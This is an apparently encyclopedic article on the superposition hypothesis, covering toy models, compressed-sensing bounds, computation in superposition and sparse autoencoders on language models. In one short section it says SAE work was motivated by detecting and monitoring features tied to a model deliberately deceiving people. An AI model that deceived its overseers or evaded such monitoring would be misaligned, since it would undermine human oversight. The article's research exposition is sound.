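# The superposition hypothesis: how neural networks might store more features than they have dimensions

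## What the hypothesis says and where it came from

The superposition hypothesis holds that a layer of an artificial neural network can represent more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in French") than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction in the space of the layer's activity. There are too many directions for all of them to be at right angles, so some overlap slightly. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed the idea in *Zoom In* to explain units in an image classifier that responded to unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The hypothesis matters for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, because it bears on whether researchers can understand a network by examining its units one at a time.

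### Neurons, features and directions

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. A list of m numbers is a point in a space of m dimensions. A neuron is a unit of a layer that takes a weighted sum of incoming numbers and passes it through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the neurons sit in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. The residual stream is the running vector that every transformer layer reads from and adds to. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes how an MLP neuron adds one fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. The stream has no neurons of its own because it applies no nonlinear function.

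The word "feature" has no agreed definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but this would include mixtures such as "cat plus car", which the term should exclude. The second counts any property that people find understandable, but this would exclude a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described, even though a protein-folding network might rely on it. They used the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They conceded that this is slightly circular. It also assumes that features sharing a neuron in a small network would get separate neurons in a big enough one, which is a substantial part of what the hypothesis is supposed to explain.

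How a network represents a feature is a further question. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the presence of a feature adds a particular vector, its feature direction, to the activation vector. The length of the addition gives the feature's intensity, and several features at once simply sum. If features 1, 2 and so on have values x₁, x₂, … and directions W₁, W₂, …, the activation vector is

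h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The engineering argument is that a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum, so it can pick out a feature in one step if that feature lies along a direction. Some researchers have since found features that do not fit on a single line, but the superposition hypothesis usually assumes that each feature has one direction.

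Feature 1 can be read back by taking the dot product of h with W₁. If all directions have length 1, this gives x₁ plus interference, which is the contribution from every other active feature whose direction overlaps W₁. Interference does less harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because features disturb each other less often if they rarely occur together. For example, most positions in a photograph contain no dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King.

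Statements of the hypothesis differ in strength. Elhage and colleagues required only that a network represent more features than it has dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, puts the number of features far above the number of dimensions.

### Cats, cars and word senses

Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, neuron by neuron. Many neurons were monosemantic, meaning that they responded to one thing, such as curves at one orientation. Others responded to several things with no common property, and the researchers called these polysemantic. A well-known example is a neuron in a late layer that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The researchers used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step until it activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible, and the images for this neuron showed whiskers and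 eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Polysemantic neurons are a practical obstacle to understanding a network because if two connected neurons each respond to five things, the weight between them could represent any of 25 relations.

One circuit in the same network suggested why training would produce such neurons. A middle layer contains a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. Olah and colleagues found no neuron in the next layer that detected only cars. Instead, the weights spread the car signal over several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. Because the network had already detected cars separately before mixing them with dogs, they inferred that the mixing, which they named superposition, had a use and was not a by-product of poor detection. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still tell which one was present,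 and the network saves neurons for other work.

That was an inference from the weights of one circuit in one network. In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the co-authors, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1.

The geometric idea predates the InceptionV1 work. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) studied how embeddings represent words with several senses, such as "tie", which can be a garment, a drawn match or an act of fastening. They proved, under a simplified model of how text arises, that such a word's vector is approximately a weighted average of the vectors its separate senses would have had, with weights set by how often each sense occurs. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into single artificial words and retrained the embeddings.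 For GloVe, a common type of embedding, the predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with up to a thousand merged pairs, and 0.77 with 30,000. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) They then searched for a shared set of directions that could be combined, a few at a time, to build every word vector. About 2,000 of these "discourse atoms" were enough, which is more than the few hundred dimensions such embeddings typically have.

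Gabriel Goh applied the idea to deeper networks in a 2016 essay, *Decoding The Thought Vector*. Goh took activation vectors from a network that reconstructs faces and one that captions photographs, and broke them into sparse sums of learned directions. The face network had directions for sunglasses, lighting and facial hair. In the captioning network, one photograph's vector split mainly into "a black and white picture" and "man with an umbrella". Goh also asked whether the networks had this sparse structure or the method had imposed it, since an algorithm that looks for sparse sums will return them either way. The same concern applies to much of the later work on language models.

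Neuroscientists had debated for decades how neurons represent concepts. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, recall the "grandmother cell", a neuron reserved for one's grandmother, which began as a joke. The opposing idea is distributed representation, where a pattern across many neurons stands for a concept. Even the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow, though the two are related, unlike a cat and a car. Neurons with mixed selectivity respond to several variables at once. Neither distributed representation nor mixed selectivity requires more features than neurons. Sparse coding is closer to the superposition hypothesis. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field described natural images as sums of a few elements drawn from a large dictionary, which may hold more elements than the image has dimensions.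 Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, uses "sparsity" to mean that only a small fraction of neurons are active at a time. In the superposition hypothesis, the term applies to features instead, and a single active feature may excite many neurons.

### Why more features can fit than dimensions

In a space of m dimensions, at most m directions can be exactly at right angles to one another. If they only need to be nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities between −ε and ε for some small ε such as 0.1, the number that fit can grow exponentially with m. One way to show this is to build N vectors at random, setting each coordinate to +1/√m or −1/√m by a coin flip. By a standard bound on sums of coin flips, the probability that two of them have a cosine similarity of magnitude ε or more is at most 2·exp(−mε²/2). There are N(N−1)/2 pairs,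 so the expected number of pairs this similar is below one as long as N is no larger than exp(mε²/4). Some draw of N vectors must then contain no such pair.

The exponential grows slowly at first. With ε = 0.1, the argument guarantees about 28,000 directions for m = 4,096 and about 780 million for m = 8,192, since doubling the width squares the number.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 also implies that a high-dimensional space can hold many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. It states that a linear map can take any N points into a space whose dimension is proportional to log N/ε², while changing no distance between them by more than a fraction ε. If the points are the origin and the tips of N perpendicular unit vectors, the map barely changes the vectors' lengths or the distances between their tips, so the angles between the vectors barely change either.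 The result is N nearly perpendicular directions in a space whose dimension grows only with the logarithm of N.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that nearly perpendicular pairs are not enough by themselves. An activation vector is a sum, and many small overlaps can add up. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering signals from few measurements, addresses this problem. If a list of n feature values has at most k nonzero values, a suitable linear compression to m numbers allows the whole list to be recovered exactly if m exceeds a constant times k·log(n/k). Random compressions are usually suitable. With a million features and 20 active at a time, k·log(n/k) is only about 216, before multiplying by the constant. Recovery is possible because two different lists with k active features each differ in at most 2k places. If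 no combination of 2k feature directions cancels to zero, no two such lists can produce the same vector.

The theorem establishes that the information survives the compression, but not that the next layer of a neural network can recover it. The usual recovery procedure solves an optimisation problem for each input, whereas a layer multiplies by fixed weights and applies a simple nonlinear function.

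For example, a network can represent five features in two dimensions by giving each a direction of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a regular pentagon. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with value 1. The dot products of the resulting vector with the five directions are 1 for feature 1, cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 for each of the other two features. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero. Subtracting 0.31 before the ReLU also removes the neighbours' false readings, but it reduces feature 1's value to 0.69.

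If a neighbouring feature is active as well, feature 1 reads 1 + cos 72° ≈ 1.31 instead of 1, but the two active features still have the highest readouts. Activating features 1 and 3 together causes a worse error, because each reads only 0.19 while feature 2, which is absent, reads 0.62. The activation vector is identical to the one that feature 2 alone would produce at strength 0.62, so no decoder could tell the two cases apart.

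How often this happens depends on sparsity. If each of the five features is independently active on 1% of inputs, two or more are active together on about one input in a thousand. If each is active half the time, that rises to 81% of inputs and the scheme is useless. With fewer directions, more features can be active at once without ambiguity. The pentagon allows only one at a time. Ivanitskiy and colleagues place red, green and blue 120 degrees apart in a plane, where each vector matches only one mixture as long as mixtures contain at most two of the colours. If all three can be mixed, a salmon pink that contains all of them gets the same vector as a dark red.

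### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation of it. They are easy to confuse because a layer that represents more features than it has neurons can't give every feature its own neuron. But neurons can also be polysemantic in a layer that doesn't represent more features than it has neurons.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features are each aligned with their own neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The neurons are now polysemantic, but the directions are still perpendicular, there are no more features than dimensions, and a dot product recovers each feature exactly. To exclude such cases, Shi and colleagues adopt a definition of superposition that requires the feature directions to overlap and a single decoder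 to recover every feature to a stated accuracy. The decoder requirement is needed because overlapping directions are useless for storage if the feature values can't be recovered.

A neuron can also end up representing several features when the network has at least as many neurons as features. Lecomte and colleagues, whose 2024 results Shi and colleagues review, found that random starting weights in such networks sometimes put several features on the same neuron, and that training could leave them there. A neuron may also look polysemantic only because the observer does not recognise the one property it responds to.

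A neuron's nonlinear function acts on one coordinate at a time, which gives features some reason to line up with the neuron axes. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such basis. In their idealised picture, you could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it without changing the network's behaviour. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether one coordinate of the stream is polysemantic, but the stream can still hold more features than it has dimensions.

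### Four claims that need different evidence

People use the word "superposition" for several claims, and they often treat support for one as support for another. The weakest claim is that superposition is possible. The mathematics above shows that it is, provided the features are sparse enough and are read in a suitable way.

Superposition is possible in principle, but training might never produce it, so the claim that small trained networks use it needs separate evidence. Experimenters can test this directly by inventing features, training a network to store them, and reading each feature's direction from the weights. Elhage and colleagues did this, and one of their networks arranged its features in a pentagon.

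Establishing whether language models use superposition in the residual stream is much harder, because nobody has a list of their features. Researchers have to estimate feature directions from activations, then show that they can recover more directions than the stream has dimensions and that the model's behaviour depends on them. A long list of candidate directions is weak evidence of superposition if the researcher chose how long the list would be.

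The claim closest to the original puzzle is that superposition is why MLP neurons look polysemantic. Evidence for it has to come from the neurons and rule out rotated features, accidents of initialisation and poor descriptions of what a neuron does as the cause. The claim could be false even if many features are in superposition in the residual stream. For example, the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 neurons in total. Even if every neuron were monosemantic and represented a different feature, each would still add its own vector to the stream, and 36,864 vectors cannot all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions.

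## Theory and toy networks

Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on invented features to see what happens when features outnumber dimensions. The networks could either drop the surplus features or store them in overlapping directions.

### The model and the role of the ReLU

The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, and then takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Otherwise it is zero. The network compresses x to m numbers, h = Wx, where column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. It then tries to rebuild the input:

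x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every feature direction, and b is a list of adjustable offsets called biases. Training minimises the squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², averaged over inputs. The importance Iᵢ weights the error on feature i, because some features matter more to a task than others. For example, a floppy-ear detector is useful in a network that classifies dog breeds.

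Without the ReLU, the network is linear and its loss behaves like the sum of two terms:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first term falls when the network represents another feature, and the second rises when directions overlap. In a linear network, the fall never exceeds the rise, so the network does best by keeping the m most important features and discarding the rest. A ReLU with a slightly negative bias sets most false readings to zero, as in the pentagon example, so overlap raises the second term much less. The errors that remain come mostly from inputs where several overlapping features are active at once.

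The case of two equally important features in one dimension can be worked out by hand. One option is to store feature 1 exactly and always output the mean of feature 2, p/2. The expected loss is the variance of feature 2, p/3 − p²/4.

The other option is to store both features in opposite directions, W = [1, −1], with zero bias. The outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are exact if at most one feature is active. If both are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two uniform draws averages 1/6, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability p², so the expected loss is p²/3.

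Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower loss than dropping a feature when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, that is, when p < 4/7. At p = 0.05, the loss is 0.00083 with sharing and 0.0160 with dropping, a factor of about 19. Without the ReLU, the same two directions would give a loss of 2(p/3 − p²/4) even with the best biases, because each reading would be wrong whenever the other feature was active. Shortening both directions to length 1/√2 reduces the linear network's loss to that of dropping a feature, and no linear arrangement does better at any p.

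### What training produces

Elhage and colleagues first trained networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network represented the five most important features in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other fifteen, as a linear network would. As the features became sparser, the network represented more of them, at first by placing less important features in opposite pairs while the most important ones stayed perpendicular to the rest. In the sparsest settings, every represented feature overlapped with others. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly, and researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic results.

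To study the transitions between regimes, Elhage and colleagues returned to two features in one dimension. They varied the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second, training ten networks at each setting. The networks either dropped the second feature, stored it opposite the first or gave it the whole dimension, and the boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp. Formulas for the three losses gave a similar map, with sharp boundaries because the best arrangement switches abruptly where two loss curves cross. However, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the version without biases exactly and found that the optimal weights sometimes change smoothly between regimes. Redwood's replication found that the map depends heavily on the choice of activation function.

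With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the overlapping directions formed regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature receives as

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The sum includes the feature itself, so a feature that overlaps with nothing has Dᵢ = 1, and each member of an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The measured values clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a shape:

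| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions used | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes solve the Thomson problem of how electrons confined to a sphere would spread out. A single network can contain many such shapes, each at right angles to the others, so each feature interferes only with the few others in its own shape. Features that tend to occur together get perpendicular directions where there is room, and features that never occur together tend to end up opposite each other. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometry was at least partly specific to their model.

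Scherlis and colleagues (2022) studied the same fraction under the name "capacity". According to Shi and colleagues, Scherlis's group proved that the capacities sum to at most m and, in a simpler quadratic model, that features share dimensions only if their values are more heavy-tailed than a normal distribution. Henighan and colleagues (2023) trained the toy model on limited numbers of examples. With few examples, it stored the examples in superposition instead of the features, and test loss peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, a pattern known as double descent.

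When many features are active at once, the regular shapes give way to patterns that are better described statistically. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the model on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, the features split into a group with vectors of substantial length and a group with vectors of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. Widening the network moved features into the first group until, at a critical width, all of them were represented. For n features with k active on average, the critical width grows in proportion to k·log(n/k), the same form as the compressed-sensing bound. The networks represented more features than they had dimensions both below and above the critical width.

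Compressed sensing left open whether a simple layer could decode the features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that it can when each feature is either on or off. If n features are stored in m dimensions and their directions are spread evenly enough, ReLU(WᵀWx + b) identifies exactly which features are active, with high probability, as long as the expected number of active features is at most of order m/log n. A guarantee for every possible combination of active features lowers the limit to order √m, even when the directions are spread as evenly as possible.

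### Computing with too few neurons

The toy model only reconstructs its input. A useful layer also has to calculate new features, and computation in superposition means doing this with fewer neurons than it would take without sharing. Elhage and colleagues tested this with the absolute value, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which takes two neurons per feature. They trained a network with 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 features without sharing, on 100 features of decreasing importance. When features were active at least 30% of the time, each neuron served one feature. At 1%, some neurons were monosemantic and others highly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all were highly polysemantic.

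In one pattern in the weights, two features shared a neuron. Feature A enters with weight 2 and leaves with weight 1/2, while feature B enters with weight −1/2 and leaves with weight 2. Both come out at the right size, but an active A also adds four times its value to B's output, and an active B adds a quarter of its value to A's. A second neuron suppresses B's output when A is active, and the final ReLU removes any negative result.

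Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni introduced a task with more outputs, which is to compute the logical AND of pairs of n on/off features. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 only if both features are on. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues instead connected each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a bias of −1, so that it responds when at least two features in its subset are on. To read the AND of features 1 and 2, they averaged the outputs of all the neurons connected to both. If both features are on, all of these neurons respond. If only features 1 and 3 are on, the only ones that respond are the few also connected to feature 3.

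For a fixed number of active features, the number of neurons needed to compute the AND of each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs grows only as a power of log n. If the inputs are in superposition, it grows roughly as √n. These bounds describe only growth rates, and the constants may be large. Shi and colleagues point out that the factor log⁸ n in the first bound is already about 25 billion for a million features (using base-2 logarithms). Hänni and colleagues also proved that the same ANDs can be read out from sufficiently wide networks with random weights. Being able to read an AND from a trained network's neurons therefore doesn't show that training put it there or that the network uses it.

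Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that computing takes more width than storing. They considered an architecture that, given the right weights, can output any chosen list of N ANDs in any order. There are at least N! such lists, so the weights must contain at least log₂(N!) bits, or roughly N·log N. A layer with m neurons has about m² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m must be at least of order √(N·log N). For a million ANDs, log₂(N!) is about 18.5 million bits, so a single square layer with 8-bit weights would need at least 1,500 neurons. They also constructed a network that comes close to the bound, using on the order of √N·log N neurons.

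Storing N sparse features takes on the order of log N dimensions. Doubling the number of stored features therefore adds a fixed number of dimensions, while doubling the number of computed features multiplies the minimum number of neurons by at least 1.4. The construction of Hänni and colleagues can use fewer neurons than this minimum because, as Shi and colleagues explain, computing all pairs is a single fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify which ANDs to compute. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) considered the opposite extreme, where every AND has its own output neuron and only the stored vector is compressed. When the number k of active features is small enough relative to n, that vector needs between 2k·log n and 16k·log n dimensions, depending on how the neurons' thresholds are set and which measure of error has to vanish.

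None of these theorems proves that training will find such weights. Braun and colleagues (2025) seemed to have an example of training doing so in their "compressed computation" model, which used 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than that of a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to a connection that carried the input around the neurons and unintentionally mixed the features slightly. The network was in effect learning ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M describes the mixing. The advantage grew with the size of M and disappeared when they removed M.

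In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and changed the loss. Under squared error, the network again learned half the features and ignored the others. When they instead penalised the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors much more weight, it computed all 100 about equally well. Each feature activated its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 combinations. When they moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output was the second feature in every case they tried.

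These results are good evidence that a small network can learn to compute in superposition, but may not do so under an ordinary loss. The absolute-value network shared neurons under squared error, but it ended in a ReLU that could remove interference, whereas the compressed-computation network had no final ReLU. Neither result settles what happens in a language model, which has a different loss and many layers.

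### Predictions about larger networks

If superposition matters outside toy models, it should help explain behavior already observed in larger ones. One candidate is adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that make a network give a wrong answer. In the toy model, the reading of feature i is the sum of all the inputs, each weighted by its overlap Wᵢ·Wⱼ, so an attacker can disturb it by slightly changing many other features at once. If the directions have length 1 and the ReLU is ignored, the best attack of size λ causes a squared error of λ²/Dᵢ on that feature. By this measure, a feature with half a dimension (Dᵢ = 1/2) is twice as vulnerable as a feature with a whole one.

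Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in trained toy networks. Vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition, but only attacks as large as 80% of the input eliminated it. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to extend the claim to real networks because there are good explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition. Shi and colleagues list Gorton and Lewis (2025) and Stevinson and colleagues (2026) among later works that propose superposition as an explanation.

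A more specific prediction concerns neural scaling laws, the regular way in which loss falls as models grow. If loss comes mainly from overlaps between random directions, doubling a model's width should halve it. This is because the squared overlap between random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, since the squared cosines between one direction and m perpendicular axes sum to 1. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2025) found this relationship in toy networks and then fitted the losses of open-weight language models, where loss was inversely proportional to width raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted exponent of 1.

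But the match doesn't establish the cause. Liu and colleagues treated tokens, the pieces of text that a language model predicts, as the features, and examined interference only in the final layer, which scores the tokens. The toy model also gives other exponents when some features are much more common than others. Guo and colleagues found that loss falls as 1/m only above the critical width at which every feature is represented, and depends only weakly on width below it. A stronger test would be to change the amount of interference in a language model and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

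### Polysemantic neurons by accident

Lecomte and colleagues offer a rival explanation of polysemantic neurons, in which accidents of initialisation can produce them even when there are enough neurons for every feature. If the random starting weights favour the same neuron for two features, noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can strengthen both features' connections to it, so that neither moves to a free neuron. For a rough estimate of how often this could happen, suppose that each of 1,000 features is assigned at random to one of 10,000 neurons. Each of the 499,500 pairs of features has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about 50 pairs would share one while more than 9,000 neurons stayed unused.

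This makes it harder to interpret a polysemantic neuron in a real network. Elhage and colleagues cited several observations in favour of their model, including that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are probably rarer. Training the same network from several random starts could help distinguish superposition from accidental sharing. Accidental pairings should differ from run to run, whereas superposition should tend to pair features that rarely occur together.

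The toy experiments don't show how much each mechanism contributes in practice, because the experimenters chose the features, their number and how often they were active. In the two-feature example, superposition becomes worthwhile below p = 4/7, but the experimenters choose p. Elhage and colleagues left open how to estimate the sparsity and importance of the features in a real model.

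## Sparse autoencoders trained on language models

If a language model stores its features in superposition, researchers need a method that can find more directions than the layer has dimensions. Principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions in data, returns at most one direction per dimension. Dictionary learning, which has no such limit, looks for a large set of directions, called a dictionary, that can be combined a few at a time to rebuild each activation vector. This is harder than compressed sensing, which takes the directions as given and solves only for the feature values.

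Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic first tried to train models without superposition, as they describe in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). Even when they let only one neuron in a layer activate at a time, the neurons still became polysemantic. To see why, suppose that four equally likely features never occur together, that each predicts a different next token, and that a single neuron is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for feature A, the network predicts A's token with certainty but must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾·ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it is on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The usual training loss of a language model can therefore favour a polysemantic neuron even where superposition is impossible.

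### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken and colleagues turned instead to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns a dictionary from a trained model's activations. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. For an activation vector h, the encoder computes a value for every latent:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

The decoder then rebuilds h from the latents' directions dᵢ and a constant vector c:

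ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise the following loss, averaged over many activation vectors:

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises every active latent, so training favours reconstructions that use few of them. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, included the length |dᵢ| because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making zᵢ small and dᵢ long.

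The penalty also shrinks the latents' values. Suppose that h = adᵢ, where dᵢ has length 1, and that only latent i is active. With c = 0, the loss is (a − zᵢ)² + λzᵢ, which is smallest at zᵢ = a − λ/2. The value is too low by λ/2, and the SAE misses the feature entirely if a is less than λ/2. Later designs control the number of active latents more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent.

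Slower algorithms could search for the best combination of latents on each input, but Bricken and colleagues worried that such a search might find features the model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder has the same form as the first half of an MLP block, so what it can compute is closer to what the model can compute.

### The hope of a complete list

Much of the interest in SAEs came from AI safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive people, and they suggested that a list of all its features could help. Testing a model on examples can't rule a behaviour out, because the volume of possible internal states grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Bricken and colleagues saw no way to search such a space unless it divides into parts that people can understand one at a time. With a complete list, a researcher could look for features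 related to deception, find out what they do and monitor them.

An incomplete list of features gives much less assurance than a complete one, because a dangerous feature might be missing. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their list was incomplete. They also warned against reading too much into the presence of a feature for lying, because a model needs one to recognise lies in a novel.

### Results from one layer to GPT-4

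Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors and focused on the one with 4,096. Some latents were active on Arabic script and others on DNA sequences. To test a description like "Arabic script", they measured how much more likely such text was when the latent was active. They also examined which next tokens each latent made more likely, which was a useful check because SAE training does not use the latents' effects on the model's output. Human raters also judged a sample of latents and neurons.

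Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the middle of the residual stream in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. One latent was active on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE had trained only on text. To check descriptions on a larger scale, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well each description fitted the text that activated the latent. Changing latents' values also changed the model's output in the expected way.

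Shi and colleagues review two other large projects from 2024. At OpenAI, Leo Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and reduced the share of dead latents to 7%. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs that covers every layer of two Gemma 2 models and selected layers of a third. Producing it took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3.

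Since then, much of the research has been about whether the latents are the model's own features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritized SAE research in March 2025 after disappointing results on practical tasks. But SAEs are still common. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) lists SAEs and transcoders among the foundations of most interpretability tools.

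A transcoder extends the method from activations to computations. It learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input through sparse latents, which can then replace the neurons. A crosscoder's latents read from and write to several layers, so a feature that persists across layers needs only one latent. Circuit tracing, as Shi and colleagues describe it, uses cross-layer transcoders, which combine the two ideas. It produces a graph of how latents influence one another and the output on a single prompt. The graph treats attention patterns as fixed and uses "error nodes" to represent what the transcoders miss. A graph that holds for all prompts would require the weights between latents, but these include interference weights, which result from overlapping feature directions and serve no purpose. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) reproduced them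 in a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Across two training runs from different random starts, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complex toy network, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not separate them. The researchers described these findings as preliminary.

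### Comparisons with random networks and random directions

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model wrote a description and then used it to predict which tokens would activate the latent. In the larger models, the predictions were about as accurate for the random copies as for the originals. Accuracy fell to near chance only in a control that replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

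One explanation is that a random network preserves sparse structure that is already in the text. Each word is absent from most positions, and a random network still passes on which word is present. Consistent with this, latents in the random copies were mostly active on one token or a few, whereas those in the trained models covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. The scores also separated trained from random networks better in small models, as Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer model. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned, but SAEs may still find learned features in trained models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar false positives from several other methods and recommends routinely comparing findings with randomised networks.

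Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. They used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In another, the directions stayed random and matched only the overall spread of the activations. The table gives results for one SAE design. Concept detection measures how well the best latents identify properties such as a text's sentiment, where 0.5 is chance. Targeted editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject without changing others.

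| Measure | Fully trained | Close to random start | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Concept detection, best latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Concept detection, five best latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Targeted editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Descriptions of the latents were also almost as accurate for the constrained SAE (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90). However, a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn up to 37 degrees from where it started, so the constrained SAEs could still have learned a good deal. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but turning one of them 37 degrees towards a feature can raise its similarity with that feature to 0.6. Entirely random directions are a stricter test, and they did much worse at reconstruction and editing, though not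 at detecting concepts.

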